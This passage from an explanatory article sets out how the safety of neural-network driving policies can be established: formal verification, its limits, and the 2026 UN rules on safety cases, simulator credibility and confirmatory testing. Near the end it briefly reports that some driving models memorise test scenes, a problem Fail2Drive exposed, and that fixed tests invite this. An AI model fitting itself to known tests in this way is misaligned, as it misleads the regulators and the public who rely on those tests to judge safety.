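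The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had trained 45 small networks to replace a very large lookup table. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks. For example, the networks it checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input that violated another property.

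Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check exactly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoided most of this work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when the proof required it.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and can now prove some properties of image classifiers with millions of weights. Most of these proofs concern small changes to one particular picture. If x is the picture, X contains every picture x′ for which

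|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Such a proof might show that slight noise in one photograph of a pedestrian can't change the network's answer. It doesn't cover a photograph of the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that step changes many pixels by much more than ε.

Size is still an obstacle, since Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion weights, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. Defining X is a harder problem, and a faster verifier would not solve it. A car needs a rule something like "for every image containing a pedestrian in the car's path, the plan is to brake". Pedestrians vary in shape, clothing and posture, and may be in shadow or half hidden by a van. A formula that picked out exactly those images would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and engineers train networks because nobody knows how to write one. Yu and colleagues make the related point that the network's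 internal numbers do not correspond to the terms of a driving rule, such as lanes, pedestrians and right of way.

Developers can prove narrower statements. They could define X as every image that a simulator can produce by moving a pedestrian around a street, but the sim-to-real gap would remain because the proof would apply only to simulated pedestrians. Without proving anything about the network itself, they could also check its plans against formal rules for safe distances, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Yu and colleagues cite. A proof based on these rules can show that a plan is safe given the positions of other road users, but it can't account for a pedestrian the car hasn't detected.

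### Why a feature does not give a failure rate

Inspection can save a developer a lot of searching. The features in GTRS point directly to a test few people would have thought of: checking whether a car obeys red lights only when it is following another vehicle. The weak reasons for lane changes in Alpamayo 1.5 also suggest where to collect more scenarios.

Inspecting the network can also help explain a failure. Suppose a car drives past a stopped school bus, and its network has a feature that normally responds to flashing red lights. If the feature was inactive, engineers should look at how the network recognises the bus. They can check whether the inactive feature explains the failure by strengthening it and running the same log again. If the car still passes the bus, that explanation is wrong or incomplete. If the feature was active in the original run, the fault lies later, in how the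 network used the information.

A policy's failure rate on the road depends on how often the car meets each type of situation and how likely it is to fail there. Inspecting the network doesn't show how often the situations occur, and it gives only indirect evidence about the probability of failure. If a pedestrian feature is active in 990 of 1,000 images containing a pedestrian, the policy might still brake in the other ten because another feature carries the same information, just as GTRS has several partly redundant features for a car ahead. Or the policy might fail far more than 1% of the time, because the feature is active but too weak to change the path, or becomes active too late for the car to stop.

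To find out, the developer has to put the policy in situations with pedestrians and count the failures. As with the school buses, showing that the failure rate is low takes thousands of independent encounters, even if the feature responds clearly to pedestrians.

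## How the 2026 United Nations rules treat simulation evidence

On June 24, 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and road tests, and must show that their simulators are credible. The rules don't set a required simulator accuracy or a sufficient number of tests. The manufacturer proposes both, and in countries that approve vehicles before sale, an authority decides whether to accept them.

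### Two legal forms

WP.29 adopted two documents with largely the same technical requirements, because countries regulate vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Regulations under this treaty are legally binding, and members recognise each other's approvals (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, Canada and China. It is a common template with no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

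GTR 26 entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the United States, China and the EU were among those voting in favour, and three countries abstained. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each member is expected to start adopting all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't. Canada held a public consultation in the spring. Before the vote, the law firm Sidley predicted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Neither UN document governs Waymo's taxis in American cities.

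Regulation 185 is not yet in force anywhere. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 treaty six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects, and a country that accepts it can still choose not to apply it from that date.

### A safety case for one situation

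Both documents center on the safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The claims are statements of what the system can do, the evidence is mainly test results, and the arguments are the reasons the evidence supports the claims. Together they must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

A complete safety case covers the whole driving task. The part that deals with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van might look like this:

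| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | By day and by night, the car avoids the pedestrian whenever a competent and careful driver would have done so |
| Track evidence | No collisions in 300 runs with a dummy, all in daylight |
| Simulation evidence | No collisions in 3,000 runs, half of them at night |
| Road evidence | Recordings that show how far ahead of cars pedestrians step out, and how fast the cars are going |
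| Argument | The simulated encounters resemble those on the road, and the simulator agreed with the track tests in daylight, so its results at night are reliable too |

If the 300 track runs are independent and representative, they show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters in daylight. The only evidence for night driving comes from the simulator. A reviewer could accept every test result in the table and still reject the argument, because a simulator that renders daylight accurately may render headlights and dark clothing poorly. The developer would then have to run track tests at night or withdraw the night half of the claim.

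### Virtual, track and road tests

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, goes through the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. The manufacturer must explain how it finds and selects scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It must also set metrics and targets for how fully its tests cover the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive). The authority then judges whether the three kinds of test, which the rules call pillars, together cover enough to support the safety case.

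The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes mean that a large mileage is not enough unless the manufacturer can show which conditions the miles covered. Foretellix concludes that miles driven do not count as evidence at all, which goes too far because road testing is one of the three pillars.

The regulation requires "reasonable coverage" but lets the manufacturer set the target, so the result depends heavily on how the manufacturer sorts driving situations into categories. If its list has a single entry for "closed freeway lane", tests with warning signs would fully cover that entry, even if the car had never encountered a lane closed with cones. According to guidance from the University of York, simulations and similar tests are good at checking hazards that engineers already know about but less suited to showing that a car can cope with unknown ones, so some tests with real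 vehicles will always be necessary.

### Proving that a simulator is credible

A simulation toolchain is the set of programs that produce a simulated drive, such as the renderer, the vehicle model and the traffic model. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, writes that the draft rules required manufacturers to document where each toolchain applies, along with its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. The draft also required them to estimate each toolchain's numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to GTR 26 added a separate paragraph on documenting each toolchain's scope and limits.

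An earlier UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, already had an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains, but with those systems a human driver remains responsible for watching the road.

If applied strictly, the documentation rule would limit how developers can use the simulators described earlier. A manufacturer using AlpaSim with replayed traffic would have to disclose that the images become less reliable away from the recorded path and that other drivers don't react. It could then hardly use those runs to claim that the car seldom causes rear-end collisions. A world model's scope is harder to define because developers use it to generate events that nobody has recorded.

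The draft called for simulation quality in proportion to the risk and set no minimum accuracy, so a simple simulator may be good enough for checking lane changes on an empty road. London thinks the drafters probably avoided a threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends on how engineers configure it, which makes toolchains very hard to compare. Manufacturers could estimate the error by statistically comparing paired road and simulated drives, but an authority would still have to decide how much error is acceptable.

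The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a method for this assessment in the autumn of 2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the document, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. It examines a simulator in three respects:

- **Performance:** how the simulator itself performs, which would include how closely its results match real ones.
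- **Development:** the process by which engineers built it. A simulator that matched the track last year may no longer do so if nobody repeated the comparison after changing the tyre model.
- **Use:** what testers do with it. A team could take an accurate, well-maintained simulator of dry roads and use it to test braking on ice.

Manufacturers can use the scheme to support an application under Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's own requirements.

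Daniel Quirke, who leads policy on automated vehicles at Wayve, welcomed the standard and said he looked forward to seeing it "cover the latest advances in simulation methods". He didn't name any, but Wayve promotes its own world model, GAIA-3, for validation, so scene generation is a likely candidate. Wayve would benefit commercially from an accepted way to qualify generated scenes, and it would also help regulators, who may otherwise have to assess such evidence without an agreed method.

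### Confirmatory tests and reports from the road

Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of these tests, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The assessor chooses scenarios based on the car's features, its operational design domain and the claims in its safety case. The scenarios can lie inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it, so the assessor can check, for example, what the car does when fog becomes thicker than it was designed for. The tests can be virtual if they stay within what the toolchain can simulate.

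An assessor who runs a virtual test on the manufacturer's own simulator can check whether the manufacturer reported its results correctly and chose its scenarios fairly, but not whether the simulator is accurate, because the same errors would affect both sets of results. The assessor needs track or road tests to check the simulator's accuracy, and the amended GTR 26 applies its track-test provisions only "when confirmatory track testing is conducted or required".

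GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed that assessors also be able to identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. Assessors could change the starting conditions of scenarios the manufacturer had already run. This would be a useful safeguard against models that memorise test scenes, a problem Fail2Drive exposed in several models.

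After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars and report problems. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain among the reportable events. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. The framework also assumes that the software doesn't learn while driving, so a car's policy should stay the same as the version the manufacturer tested.

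These reports also help check the simulator. Suppose a safety case predicts two emergency manoeuvres per 100,000 miles, and the first annual report shows 60 in a million miles. That is three times the predicted rate, far too many to be chance. Either the simulator is too optimistic or the simulated situations were easier than those on the road. Either way, the manufacturer would need to revise the safety case.

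### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires a level of safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) points out that this standard is higher than the average driver's level of safety. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of average drivers, so the comparison can't by itself show that the cars would meet the standard.

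The British government has been trying for years to settle on a safety standard for automated vehicles. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver who is safer than average. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer. In a later consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

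In workshops for the department, members of the public often found the phrase ambiguous and tended to describe such a driver by behaviour rather than crash statistics. A July 2026 proposal for official guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would accept several approaches, such as comparing the car with a model of a reference driver or checking it against a list of good behaviours. Manufacturers would have to explain their choice, and the proposal does not presume that any one approach is better.

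The manufacturer's choice of human-driver model could decide whether a car passes. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, Waymo's car did better than a simulated human who approached at the same speed, but might have done worse than one who had already slowed down for the children nearby. An authority that lets the manufacturer choose the model therefore needs to examine that choice as closely as the test results.

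The rules also contain some absolute requirements. Under the draft of GTR 26, an automated system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and must obey traffic rules. The requirement to obey traffic rules would cover failures like those behind Waymo's school bus recall, in which the cars broke the law without hitting anyone.

### Judgement or pass marks

When Japan's representative presented the drafts to WP.29 in March 2026, he said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes a report of that session. A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control hazards, and auditors check whether the company follows them.

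The rules take this approach partly because they have to apply to very different vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the framework is meant to cover everything from motorway driving to complex city streets. A fixed set of tests that suited a motorway system would provide little evidence about a robotaxi. Developers could also train a neural network on the fixed tests, which would make a pass less informative. Industry groups praised the rules for leaving room for innovation.

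The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, supported adopting GTR 26 but criticised the January draft. It argued that nobody can yet measure whether a system matches a competent and careful driver, and that the draft gave no threshold for "sufficient" validation, so testing might never end. It also found the rules on simulation too prescriptive, because they extended to the qualifications of individual staff. It wanted the rules to set objective performance measures for particular scenarios and let manufacturers decide how to meet them.

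The alliance has a practical reason for this preference. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards must be objective enough for them to tell whether they comply. But the alliance's objection also matters outside the US. It says that rules about a company's procedures don't set a minimum level of safety, and that the outcome depends on the judgement of the people involved. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions. Under the 1958 treaty, approval by a lenient authority could then allow the car to be sold in other countries as well.

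The guidance document is supposed to reduce such differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), one aim is to make manufacturers, authorities and inspectors apply the rules consistently. The drafters planned to submit a version to the UN working group in September 2026. Pass marks would still require someone to judge which scenarios to use and where to set the marks, but those judgements would be public and the same for every manufacturer.

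The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the officials who register vehicles and license drivers. In its comments, AAMVA (2026) supported the safety case but asked the US government to add independent review, public summaries and regular updates based on experience. Public summaries seem especially valuable, because outsiders cannot judge the manufacturer or the authority if only those two have read the safety case. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they were not "the definitive validation of this technology" and that the true test would be experience on the road.

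China's representative told the UN working group in January that the country's national regulation would build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions. If these include fixed tests, regulators elsewhere could see whether the tests catch faults that a review of the safety case misses. A manufacturer that sells in China and Europe may have to prepare for both sets of rules.

Developers have started to build tools for assembling the evidence. NVIDIA's Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation) combines simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in service. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre* reports that Halos SAFE defines scenarios with measurable conditions and criteria, so that engineers can repeat a test and trace each result. The framework's partners include Mercedes, Volvo and the inspection company TÜV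 Rheinland. Halos SAFE is not a certification and does not guarantee that a car is safe.

Traceable results would make an assessor's work easier, but they don't make the evidence independent. A carmaker could use NVIDIA's Alpamayo model to drive the car, NVIDIA's simulator to test it and NVIDIA's framework to organise the results. If the model's training and the simulator have the same gap, for instance because both rely on similar recordings, the documents could be complete and consistent without revealing it. An authority would then have good reason to ask for track tests or results from another company's simulator.
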